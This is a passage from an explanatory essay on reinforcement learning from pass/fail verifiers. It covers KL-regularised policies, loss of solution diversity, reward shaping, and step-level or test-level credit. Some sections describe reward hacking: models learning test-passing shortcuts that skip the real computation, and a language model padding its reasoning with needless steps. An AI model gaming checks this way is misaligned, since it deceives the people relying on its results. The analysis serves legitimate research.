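With an all-or-nothing reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the original weight of every correct output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the correct outputs keep their original ratios. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the filtered model. In the five-output example, β = 0.455 gives a pass rate of 90% and the probabilities (0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05). Gradient training without the penalty reaches the same pass rate but gives the second output a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.40.

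The same β means different things for different models. Dymetman derives the pass rate it aims at:

$$\mu = \frac{A_1 e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A_1 + A_1 e^{1/\beta}}.$$

To reach a 90% pass rate, a base model that succeeds half the time needs β = 0.455, while one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs half that, 0.228. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate and working out β from it, which requires an estimate of the base model's pass rate. Some developers drop the penalty altogether.

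Dymetman argues that a small penalty, though enough in theory to preserve variety, often fails to do so in practice because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. The choice is then among imperfect policies, and when β is small, their scores depend almost entirely on the pass rate. Dymetman compares two such policies in the five-output example. One stays close to the filtered model and succeeds 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. The narrower policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

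Dymetman also trained a tiny sequence model to demonstrate this. It generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. After training, 97% of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

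The policy's limits explain only part of this collapse. The policy could still produce three valid sequences with a 100% pass rate, for example by always starting and ending with 0 and varying the middle symbol, which would score higher under the penalty than producing only 000. The limits therefore explain the loss of six of the nine valid sequences, but the loss of two more must come from the path that training took. Dymetman found that a policy able to represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when β was small, though much less when training started from a solution found with a larger β. This is what one would expect if the more likely output increases its lead early, before the penalty has much effect.

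Dymetman's preferred remedy is to reverse the divergence and minimise $\text{KL}(p_* \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes very large if the policy π gives almost no probability to a correct output. Two papers that Dymetman cites, including one Dymetman co-wrote, report more varied solutions with such objectives. However, this remedy can leave a limited policy with a low success rate. In the three-symbol example, the policy that minimised the reversed divergence succeeded only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model. The method also needs samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it, which are scarce when the base model rarely succeeds.

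### Shortcuts and lucky answers

The same arithmetic applies to solutions the designer did not want. Suppose a model writes a real solution to a programming task once in 100,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts it writes a shortcut that returns the answers the tests expect without doing the computation. If the verifier accepts both, the shortcut makes up 100 of every 101 successes, so the filtered model would use it about 99% of the time. The softmax policy described above would use it even more often, because the shortcut starts out much more likely than the real solution. The search also finds the shortcut after about 1,000 attempts on average, probably before it has found any real solution.

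Improving the verifier a little hardly helps. If it rejects half of the shortcuts, they still make up 98% of successes, and it has to reject 99% of them before real solutions are equally common. Repetition can help if the rejections are random, such as when the verifier draws new test cases each time. If the shortcut then succeeds half the time and the real solution always succeeds, each round of success conditioning halves the ratio of shortcuts to real solutions, and real solutions are more common after seven rounds. If the verifier always accepts the shortcut, repetition doesn't change the ratio.

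Right answers reached by faulty reasoning are a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, working out the answer properly 10% of the time and guessing otherwise. It is right 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its right answers are guesses, so a single round of imitating its successes would train it mostly on guesses. But working the answer out is four times as reliable as guessing, so over many questions each round multiplies the odds that the model works it out by four. If the model applies the same habits to every question, the share of answers it works out properly rises from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%.

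Guessing is easy to remove because it usually fails. A flawed method that gives the right answer 90% of the time is much harder to remove. If the model starts by using it on 99% of questions and a sound method on the other 1%, success conditioning takes about 44 rounds to make the two equally common. A flawed method that happens to work on every training question never becomes less common. An answer-checker therefore selects for methods that are reliable on the training tasks, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

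### Which solutions evolution finds first

Evolutionary searches have a similar bias, and biologists have measured it in some detail. They distinguish the *genotype*, the genes themselves, from the *phenotype*, the form or behaviour the genes produce. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, define the frequency of a phenotype p as

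$$F_p = \frac{N_p}{N_G},$$

where $N_p$ is the number of genotypes that produce it and $N_G$ is the number of all genotypes. In the systems they review, most genotypes produce a small minority of the phenotypes.

Schaper and Louis simulated populations of RNA molecules, which are chains of four kinds of chemical letter that fold into shapes. The time a population took to find a new shape was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations from its current shape produced the new one, which depended roughly on the new shape's overall frequency. They estimate that discovery times for the shapes reachable from one starting shape span about ten orders of magnitude. Shape frequencies differ more for longer molecules. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* puts the gap between the most and least frequent shapes at ten orders of magnitude for chains of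 20 letters and more than 50 for chains of 100.

If one shape arises 100 times as often as another and the two are equally fit, the common one will be the first to take over about 99% of the time, the same figure as for the shortcut. Schaper and Louis tested a case in which the rarer shape was fitter. Populations started from a third shape, less fit than either, and no single mutation led from one of the two target shapes to the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it arose earlier and more often. When mutations were rare, the whole population shared one genotype for a long time and kept producing the same mutants, so the common shape also tended to arise in bursts that gave it repeated chances to take over.

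So bias can outweigh a difference in fitness, and when fitness is tied, nothing opposes the bias. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) studied such a tie in simulations where a genome describes a set of square tiles and which edges stick together, and the tiles assemble themselves into a shape. Fitness was highest for shapes of exactly 16 tiles and fell as the size moved away from 16. Shapes could therefore earn partial credit for size, but all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes had the same fitness.

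Only 17 of the possible 16-tile shapes, about one in 770,000, look the same after a quarter turn. Yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection can't explain this, because it didn't favour symmetry. Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection, and the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes in that sample closely predicted which ones evolved.

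Symmetric shapes are common because they take fewer instructions. A shape made of repeated parts can reuse the same few tiles, so most of the genome is free to vary without changing the result. If one shape requires 20 particular bits and another requires 40, random genomes produce the first about a million times as often. Johnston and colleagues express the general rule as an upper bound on the probability of a phenotype,

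$$P(p) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(p) - b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(p)$ measures how long a description the phenotype needs, and a and b are constants for the system. They found the same bias towards simplicity in natural RNA and in the symmetry of protein complexes. The evidence from nature is less direct than the simulations, because natural selection may have favoured some simple structures for other reasons. They also put part of the close numerical match between their tile model and real proteins down to chance.

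Simple solutions are often good, but the bias towards simplicity would favour a simple shortcut just as strongly. For example, a program that prints a fixed answer is shorter than one that computes it.

### Why robust solutions last

Mutation affects which solutions last as well as which ones arise. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested the theory that selection favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, even if the fastest single genotype is in another group. They evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. Each pair shared an ancestor, but one population mutated four times as fast as the other. The results confirmed the theory's prediction, and the researchers called the effect "survival of the flattest". Caltech, where some of them worked, compared the competing groups to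 a high, narrow peak and a lower, flatter one. Most mutations ruin a program on the narrow peak, but mutations on the flatter one often do no harm, so the slower programs there can win when mutation rates are high.

A small calculation shows where the change comes. Suppose one program copies itself at a rate of 2 but has 50 instructions that it can't afford to lose, and another copies itself at 1.5 but has only 20. If each instruction mutates with probability μ, the rates at which they produce working copies are

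$$2(1-\mu)^{50} \quad \text{and} \quad 1.5(1-\mu)^{20}.$$

The fast program wins if the mutation rate μ is below about 1%, and the robust one wins above that. With an all-or-nothing reward, both programs would have the same fitness as long as they worked, so the robust one would win at any mutation rate. At Avida's rate of 0.25%, its advantage would be about 8% per generation.

Schaper and Louis saw the effects of both frequency and robustness in their simulations. Common phenotypes are usually also robust, since many neighbouring genotypes produce the same form, so a rare phenotype is at a double disadvantage. They stress that the two effects are different, because robustness matters once a common and a rare phenotype are competing, while frequency can settle the outcome before the rare one has appeared.

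### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

For language models, researchers look for narrowing by comparing pass@1 with pass@k. On a single task with pass rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Dymetman cites three papers which found that training with all-or-nothing rewards often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's. The trained model was right more often on a single try, but given many tries it solved fewer of the problems.

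Settling on one correct answer per task can't lower pass@k by itself, because pass@k counts a task as solved whichever correct answer turns up. The drop must come from tasks affecting each other. Suppose that method A solves 60% of tasks, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which task needs which. A base model that uses A 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 52% and a pass@8 of 99%. The reward scores single attempts, so maximizing it would make the model use A every time. That would raise pass@1 to 60% but lower pass@8 to 60%.

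Adding randomness may not be enough to prevent this. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a bonus for entropy during the first 500 steps and without it for the next 500. They tried two versions of the bonus. With both, entropy rose while the bonus lasted, but the final accuracy was no better than in an ordinary run. Entropy measures the variety of wrong answers as well as right ones, so higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has kept more ways to succeed.

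Jia and colleagues also varied how strongly training amplified the difference between right and wrong answers. The strongest settings plateaued earliest, while the weakest improved for longer but ended with lower accuracy, so slower sharpening wasn't better in itself. Their own method divides a fixed total reward for each task among the successful attempts, so training reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rare. It raised scores by up to 12.5 points on one mathematics competition and 10 on two others, often while entropy fell. Ten points on a 30-problem competition is only three problems. Every success on a task gets the same share, so the method changes how strongly training reinforces successes on each task without favoring one successful solution over another.

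### Does the training reach anything new?

Researchers disagree about what falling pass@k scores imply. Dymetman cites *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025), among other papers, and takes this line of evidence to suggest that the training mostly concentrates probability on a subset of solutions the base model could already produce. If a base model solves more problems than its trained version when both get enough attempts, it is hard to argue that the training added more than it removed.

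Brun and Sun prove that success conditioning never introduces an action the starting policy didn't take, which seems to support that view. But this does little to settle the question for language models, because a softmax gives every token some probability. A base model can therefore produce any text in principle, and in that sense no solution is new. The practical question is whether the base model would produce a given solution within a feasible number of attempts.

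The lock shows how much these two meanings of "new" can differ. A policy that sets each of the 20 switches by coin toss has about a 0.1% chance of opening the lock in 1,000 attempts. A policy that gets each switch right nine times in ten has a 99% chance of opening it within 40. On any practical pass@k test, the second policy can do something the first can't, even though it differs only in how often it gets each switch right. A long proof or program may be similar, with each step fairly common in the base model's output but the whole sequence almost impossible.

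A model can also pass the pass@k test by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would find the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, and in 256 attempts 23% of the time. Real models don't guess uniformly, but some of a base model's advantage at large k may come from answers it didn't work out. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would give a fairer comparison.

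Other results suggest that the loss of coverage depends on the training method. According to Dymetman, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues improved both pass@1 and pass@k by replacing the usual divergence. Liu and colleagues reward the correct opening of a failed attempt, and also report higher scores on both measures than with training on outcomes alone. Jia and colleagues argue that a plateau needn't mark the limit of what a model can learn, because different algorithms plateau at different levels of performance. Most of these comparisons are between training methods, so they are good evidence that narrowing is partly avoidable but weaker evidence that training reaches solutions the base model would never find.

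The case that training narrows the range of solutions is therefore stronger than the case that it can't reach new ones. A search can move away from its starting tendencies if it keeps succeeding at something along the way, because each success changes what it is likely to produce next. In Avida, the rewards for simpler functions had this effect.

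## Reward shaping and when it leaves the goal unchanged

The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to do things they would almost never have done by chance. To make a bird peck a particular spot in its cage, he first fed it whenever it turned slightly towards the spot. Once it did this often, he fed it only for moving towards the spot, then for getting closer, and finally for touching the spot with its beak. He called this *shaping* by successive approximation, and noted that the probability of the finished behaviour may be zero at the start.

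Shaping doesn't always work. Two of Skinner's students, Marian and Keller Breland, tried to train a pig and a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for food. The pig rooted the coins into the ground and the raccoon rubbed them together, as each would have done with food.

*Reward shaping* means adding extra reward to guide a search towards the original goal. The term comes from Skinner, who kept raising the standard when he trained birds, so a bird that only turned its head soon earned nothing. But a program's extra reward usually stays the same throughout training, so the learner can keep collecting it.

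### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

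Similar loops have appeared in later systems. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that went round in circles instead of finishing the race. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a language model rewarded for each good reasoning step padded its answers with needless steps.

### Paying for progress in a corridor

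A small example shows how the loop arises and how to remove it. An agent starts at square 0 of a corridor and can step forward or back. Reaching square 20 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives t steps later counts for $0.99^t$ as much. Walking straight to the goal therefore earns $0.99^{19}$, or 0.83.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every forward step. The straight walk now earns 2.65. But an agent that walks to square 19 and then paces between squares 18 and 19 forever earns 5.85, because half of its pacing steps are forward.

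Rewarding position instead of movement makes things worse. If the reward for each step is a tenth of the number of the square the agent reaches, the agent can get almost the maximum reward on every step by staying near the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping and contrasts it with a reward for improvement in position.

To pay for improvement, let Φ(s) be a tenth of the square's number, and set it to 0 at the goal, where the attempt ends. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

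$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | Pacing next to the goal forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.1 per forward step | 2.65 | 5.85 |
| A tenth of the square's number, every step | 19.3 | 170 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.83 | 0 |

With this last reward, stepping from square 10 to square 11 earns 0.089 and stepping back loses 0.11, so a round trip loses a little. The last step earns 1 for reaching the goal but subtracts the 1.9 of potential at square 19, for a net reward of −0.9. Finishing is still the best choice, because an agent that never finishes from square 19 loses the whole 1.9 in the long run.

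### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever function of the state Φ is. A state here means everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Φ is called a *potential* by analogy with height, since a walk that ends where it began has no net gain in height.

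The proof adds up the extra reward over one attempt. If the attempt passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If Φ is 0 wherever an attempt can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. If the attempt never ends, the first term goes to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and their order stays the same.

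Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem needs a further condition. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) assumes that every policy is certain to reach a final state eventually. Klassen also points out that the shift applies to all policies, not only the best ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

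The factor γ and the end of an attempt are both easy to get wrong in a program. Without γ, a round trip in the corridor would earn 0.1 and then lose only 0.099 after discounting, so the agent would gain a little on every lap. Many programs stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps. If the code treats that as an ending but leaves Φ at its usual value, the agent earns extra reward for being close to the goal when time runs out.

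Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the task. Other bonuses can still be harmless. In the corridor, a bonus of up to about 0.02 per forward step leaves the straight walk optimal, because pacing then earns too little to be worth delaying the goal. But that limit depends on the discount factor and the reward for success, and in a new task the designer may not be able to work it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of changes to the reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

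*Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, traces the idea to work by Evan Porteus in 1975, before its use in machine learning. According to the notes, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so a designer can revise Φ during training. The sum still telescopes if it uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits that state.

### Methods that see only the total

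The cancellation that leaves the goal unchanged also limits what shaping can do. If a search uses only the discounted total of each attempt, and all attempts start from the same state, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every score. Evolutionary selection then ranks the candidates as before. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, so if all eight attempts in a group fail, their advantages are still zero.

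For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't reward an attempt for ending close to a solution. Suppose an agent sets the 20 switches of the lock one after another and then tries the bolt. The potential could rise by 0.05 for each correct switch, but it has to return to 0 when the attempt ends. An attempt with 19 switches right therefore loses the 0.95 it gained and earns the same total reward as one with none right.

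If the designer lets the agent keep the credit, the theorem no longer applies. For example, one policy might always get exactly 19 switches right, while another opens the lock one time in ten and otherwise gets five right. With the all-or-nothing reward, the second policy scores higher, 0.1 to 0. If the agent keeps 0.05 per correct switch on top of the reward for opening, and there is no discounting, the first policy scores 0.95 and the second 0.425, so training would favour the policy that never opens the lock.

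Shaping may not help an agent learn from failed attempts, even when the method credits steps separately. Some policy-gradient methods credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. Shaping changes that sum by $-\Phi(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state in which the agent acted and $\Phi$ is the potential. The change is the same for every action available in that state, so it works like a baseline and doesn't alter the average gradient. If no attempt ever succeeds, the average gradient is still zero.

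### Why learned values can use it

Shaping does give direction to methods that learn the value of each action and update it after a single step. *Q-learning* is the standard example. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s, and after each step moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

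Without F, if every estimate starts at 0, none of the corridor's estimates change until the agent first reaches the goal, and then only the estimate for the last step rises. If the agent walks straight to the goal on every later attempt, the increase spreads back one square per attempt, and the estimate at square 0 first changes on the 20th. With F, the first step forward earns 0.099, so the estimates immediately favour moving forward.

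Where does this direction come from, if shaping adds nothing to the total? The bracket in the formula can be rearranged as

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right].$$

Q-learning with shaping makes the same updates as ordinary Q-learning whose estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s). It therefore behaves like ordinary Q-learning that starts with Φ(s), the designer's estimate of how good state s is, as its guess for every action in that state.

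Experience can erase the starting guess that shaping provides. If a policy never succeeds, the true value of each state with shaping is −Φ(s), and once the learner has estimated these values accurately, all actions in a given state look equally good. Shaping can lead a learner to its first success sooner, but only if that success comes before the guess is erased.

The potential can also be a bad guess, such as one that is highest at the wrong end of the corridor. The theorem holds for any potential, so the best policy stays the same, but it becomes harder to learn.

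### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the discounted reward an agent can expect from each state if it plays perfectly. In the corridor that is $0.99^{19-s}$ for square s. Every forward step, including the last, then earns a total reward of 0, and every backward step brings a penalty of about 2% of the current square's value. An agent could play perfectly by looking only one step ahead, but a designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task.

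In practice, potentials are estimates. Ng and colleagues tested two kinds in grid worlds where each step gives a reward of −1. In the simpler world, the agent's moves succeed with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction, so it makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move. They set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which approximates the total reward still to come. The agent learned faster with this potential than without it, and a potential half as large also sped up learning.

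The other world has numbered flags that the agent must collect in order before going to the goal. Here Φ depends on subgoals. If n of the five stages are complete and the whole journey should take about t steps, then

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

For a journey of 40 steps, Φ starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The formula requires only a list of the stages and a rough estimate of the total length, not the best route. This is much less information than a full solution, but more than a verifier requires.

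### Searching for a smell in the wind

In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) tested shaping on a larger problem with an all-or-nothing reward. A model insect searches a grid of 81 by 41 points for the source of an odour. Turbulence breaks the odour into patches, so the insect can't follow a rising concentration. At each step it either detects the odour or doesn't, and far from the source it usually doesn't. The insect keeps a probability for each place the source could be, and updates these probabilities, together called its *belief*, after every step. The reward is 1 for finding the source and 0 for everything else.

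The researchers computed the insect's policy with a planning algorithm called Perseus. They gave it a sample of 45,000 beliefs, and it repeatedly revised the value of each from the values of the beliefs that could follow. As in Q-learning, these revisions spread the reward at the source backwards. The shaping used a potential that rises as the insect gets closer to the source, averaged over the places it could be. One version of the potential changed by 0.1 per grid step, and another changed with the square of the distance.

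With a good potential, Perseus needed far fewer rounds of revision to produce a good policy. Without shaping, it never produced as good a policy, however many rounds the researchers ran. From one starting point at a medium odour strength, the insect using the finished policy took an average of 39 steps more than the shortest path, compared with 44 for the best rule of thumb they tested and 75 for *infotaxis*, a well-known rule that always seeks the most information.

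On small grids of around 100 points, shaping was unnecessary and even counterproductive. It sometimes made the policy's quality swing from one round to the next, usually more so when the potential was large. The best potential also depended on the discount factor, γ. The version with 0.1 per grid step worked very well at γ = 0.98 but poorly at every other value Heinonen and colleagues tried. They recommend choosing γ first.

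This is consistent with the theorem, because shaping leaves the exact optimum unchanged, but Perseus only approximates it from a limited sample of beliefs, and changing the rewards can make that approximation better or worse. The result also provides little evidence about finding a first success, because the planner starts with a complete model of the task, including the reward for reaching the source. With shaping, information about that reward spread to distant states faster.

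Heinonen and colleagues warn against rewarding the insect for each detection of the odour. Detections help it locate the source, but this bonus doesn't have the potential form, and the insect could do well by lingering where the odour is strong, like the bicycle riding in a circle.

### When shaping saves samples

The 1999 theorem concerns the final result of learning, not how long learning takes. In 2022 Abhishek Gupta and colleagues analysed learning time for a learner that explores by giving itself a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They assumed that the designer can supply an estimate of each state's value that is correct to within a known factor. The learner uses this estimate to reduce the bonus for states that can't be worth much, and to cap its own optimistic estimates of their value.

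Suppose a side passage leads off the corridor, and the main route is worth at least 0.5. If the estimate guarantees that nothing in the passage is worth more than 0.3, the learner can leave the passage largely unexplored. With a looser upper limit of 0.6, it would have to explore the passage. The number of samples therefore depends mostly on the states that the estimate can't rule out. On this analysis, shaping saves the most samples in tasks where a rough estimate rules out most of the states. The learner in the analysis builds the estimate into its exploration instead of adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to every method called shaping.

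### Turning a yes-or-no problem into a graded one

An evolutionary search usually sees only one score per candidate, so potential-based shaping can't help it. It needs a final score that differs between failures. If each candidate gets the same score every time it is evaluated, the designer can keep the goal unchanged by giving complete success the highest score. This doesn't ensure that the score helps the search, since the Trap function described earlier also scores its solution highest but leads a search away from it. It is harder to find a score that rises along some route to success.

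Some problems have a natural graded score. A *cap set*, for example, is a collection of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three of the points on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and for years the largest known cap set had 496. If a search scores each candidate 1 for being a cap set with more than 496 points and 0 otherwise, nearly every candidate gets 0. The search could instead aim for the largest cap set it can build and use the size as the score.

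FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2023, took the second approach and found a cap set of 512 points. A language model writes variations on a short program, and the system keeps the ones that score well. The program gives each point on the grid a priority instead of listing the points in the set. Fixed code then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Every program that runs therefore produces a valid set, and even a poor program gets a score the search can compare with others.

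Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best on problems with a rich score rather than a binary one. They put theorem proving outside its scope because it is unclear what would provide a rich enough score.

AlphaEvolve, a successor that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, added a second measure where the natural score was too coarse. One of its tasks was to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the count had stood at 49 since Volker Strassen's work in 1969, and AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Scoring programs by this count alone would give the same score to every program that reached 49. AlphaEvolve's candidates are search programs that start from random numbers, so it ran each one from several random starts and also scored the fraction of starts that reached that program's best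 count. A program that reaches 49 on three starts in ten then ranks above one that reaches it on one in ten.

That fraction estimates a pass rate. The same method works for any candidate that behaves randomly. It resembles Hinton and Nowlan's model, where fitness depended on how soon an organism learned the right network, and it has the same limit. After ten runs, a candidate that succeeds once in 1,000 runs will usually look no better than one that never succeeds.

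We can't tell from these discoveries how much the graded scores contributed. Measuring that requires running the same search without the intermediate scores, as in the Avida experiment.

Recasting also depends on whether near-solutions are useful. If a set of 513 points contains a single line, removing one point from that line leaves a valid cap set of 512. But removing a false step from a proof leaves a gap, and filling it may be as hard as proving the theorem.

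## Credit for steps and for passed tests in language-model training

A failed proof or program usually has parts that can be judged separately, such as the lines of a derivation or a program's output on each test. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for the parts that are correct. Developers who train language models can instead give a *process reward* for each intermediate step, or a fraction of the reward for each test passed. How much this helps depends heavily on how the parts combine into the final score.

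### When a total reveals the steps

Suppose an attempt has H steps and each step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that has n recorded attempts and can't make new ones, a setting known as *offline* learning. The learner has M candidate rules for rewarding steps, one of which is the true rule, and picks the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the chosen rule estimates any policy's average reward with an error of at most about

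$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. C measures *coverage*, which compares two policies: the one whose reward the learner wants to estimate and the one that made the recordings. For each situation and action, divide how often the first policy produces that pair by how often the second does. C is the largest of these ratios.

For example, suppose the lock displays the number of correct switches, the recorded settings were chosen by coin tosses, and the learner must evaluate a policy that always gets every switch right. If a situation is the number of the next switch, the policy makes the right choice in each situation twice as often as the coin tosses do, so C is 2. Coverage of whole settings is far worse, because the policy produces the winning setting every time and coin tosses produce it one time in 1,048,576. The theorem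 requires only coverage of individual choices in each situation. In this example, as few as 21 recorded settings can reveal all 20 correct positions, since each displayed total gives a linear equation in the switches' contributions.

The result is surprising because a rule could badly overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still fit the totals. The proof shows that such errors can't cancel on every attempt when many attempts pass through the same situation. Any route into that situation can combine with any route out of it, so an error that varied between routes would show up in some of the totals.

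The guarantee is much weaker for language models that choose one token at a time. For these models, the situation is all the text so far, so coverage of the last situation means coverage of the whole response, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they apply their analysis to training on preferences. C can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the response, as it would for the lock if each situation included the positions of all the earlier switches.

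Even with good coverage, a learner that sees only total rewards needs more data than one that sees each step's reward. For step rewards between 0 and 1, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner given only totals needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recorded attempts to get within ε of the best policy. The known lower bound for a learner that sees every step's reward is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to combining H step rewards into one total, because it appears even in a problem with two actions per step and no randomness in what follows them.

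Online learners choose their own attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that totals are also nearly as good as step rewards in this setting, under two main conditions. There must be a single mixture of situations and actions that covers, to within a moderate factor, everything any candidate policy would do. The learner's models must also be able to represent the true rewards and values, and must remain adequate as the learner updates them. The number of attempts needed then grows in proportion to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, about H times as many as an established method needs with step rewards.

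Without such coverage, learning from total rewards alone can take exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the learner knows in advance what each action leads to and the reward function has d parameters. Known methods that receive a reward for each step need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. If the learner sees only the total, the number of attempts needed to get within 0.1 grows exponentially in d.

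A total can hide this much when the rewards for two steps offset each other. Suppose the first step earns 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for successively better choices, and the second step earns whatever brings the total to 0.5. The first step's rewards increase as the choice improves, but the total stays the same. Chen and colleagues base their proof on a known problem in which the total is flat except near one hidden direction in d-dimensional space, where it rises.

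### When only complete success counts

All these results concern rewards that add up. The outcome of a proof is a product instead: if each step scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the attempt scores 1 only if all the steps do. Ren and Xie prove that learning from recorded outcomes of this kind can take exponentially many attempts, even when nothing is random and C is at most 2. In the worst case, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy is at least

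$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right).$$

With 20 steps, it takes more than 262,144 recorded attempts to bring the shortfall below one eighth. The hard cases differ only in a hidden string of H bits, like the lock's combination.

Ren and Xie also measure how much information is lost when only the outcome is seen. For two possible sets of step rewards, they divide the squared difference between the step rewards by the squared difference between the outcomes, both averaged over the recordings. For example, two locks might have combinations that differ only at switch 7, with recordings of attempts that set each switch by a coin toss. The locks' rewards for switch 7 differ on every attempt. If the score is the number of correct switches, the totals also differ every time, so the ratio is 1. With an all-or-nothing score, the outcomes differ only for the two settings that open one of the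 locks, and the ratio is 524,288. Learning takes only a polynomial number of attempts if this ratio and a similar one for the learner's value estimates stay small, and if the way the step rewards combine meets some conditions.

The exponential bound applies to recordings with almost no successes. A base model that solves a problem one time in ten is in a much better position, because its successes show which sequences of steps work. For problems the model never solves, the theorem is a reason to look for a score that adds up instead of multiplying. A program's tests can provide such a score, because a verifier can report how many tests the program passed as well as whether it passed them all.

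### Credit for each test passed

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed lets training compare failed attempts, but it can also change which policy earns the highest average reward, as credit for correct switches did in the lock example. Suppose policy A passes every test in 30% of its attempts and none in the rest, while policy B passes 60% of the tests in every attempt. The next table gives their average rewards under several rules.

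| Reward for an attempt | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fraction passed, plus 0.5 for passing all | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fraction passed, plus 2 for passing all | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cube of the fraction passed | 0.30 | 0.22 |

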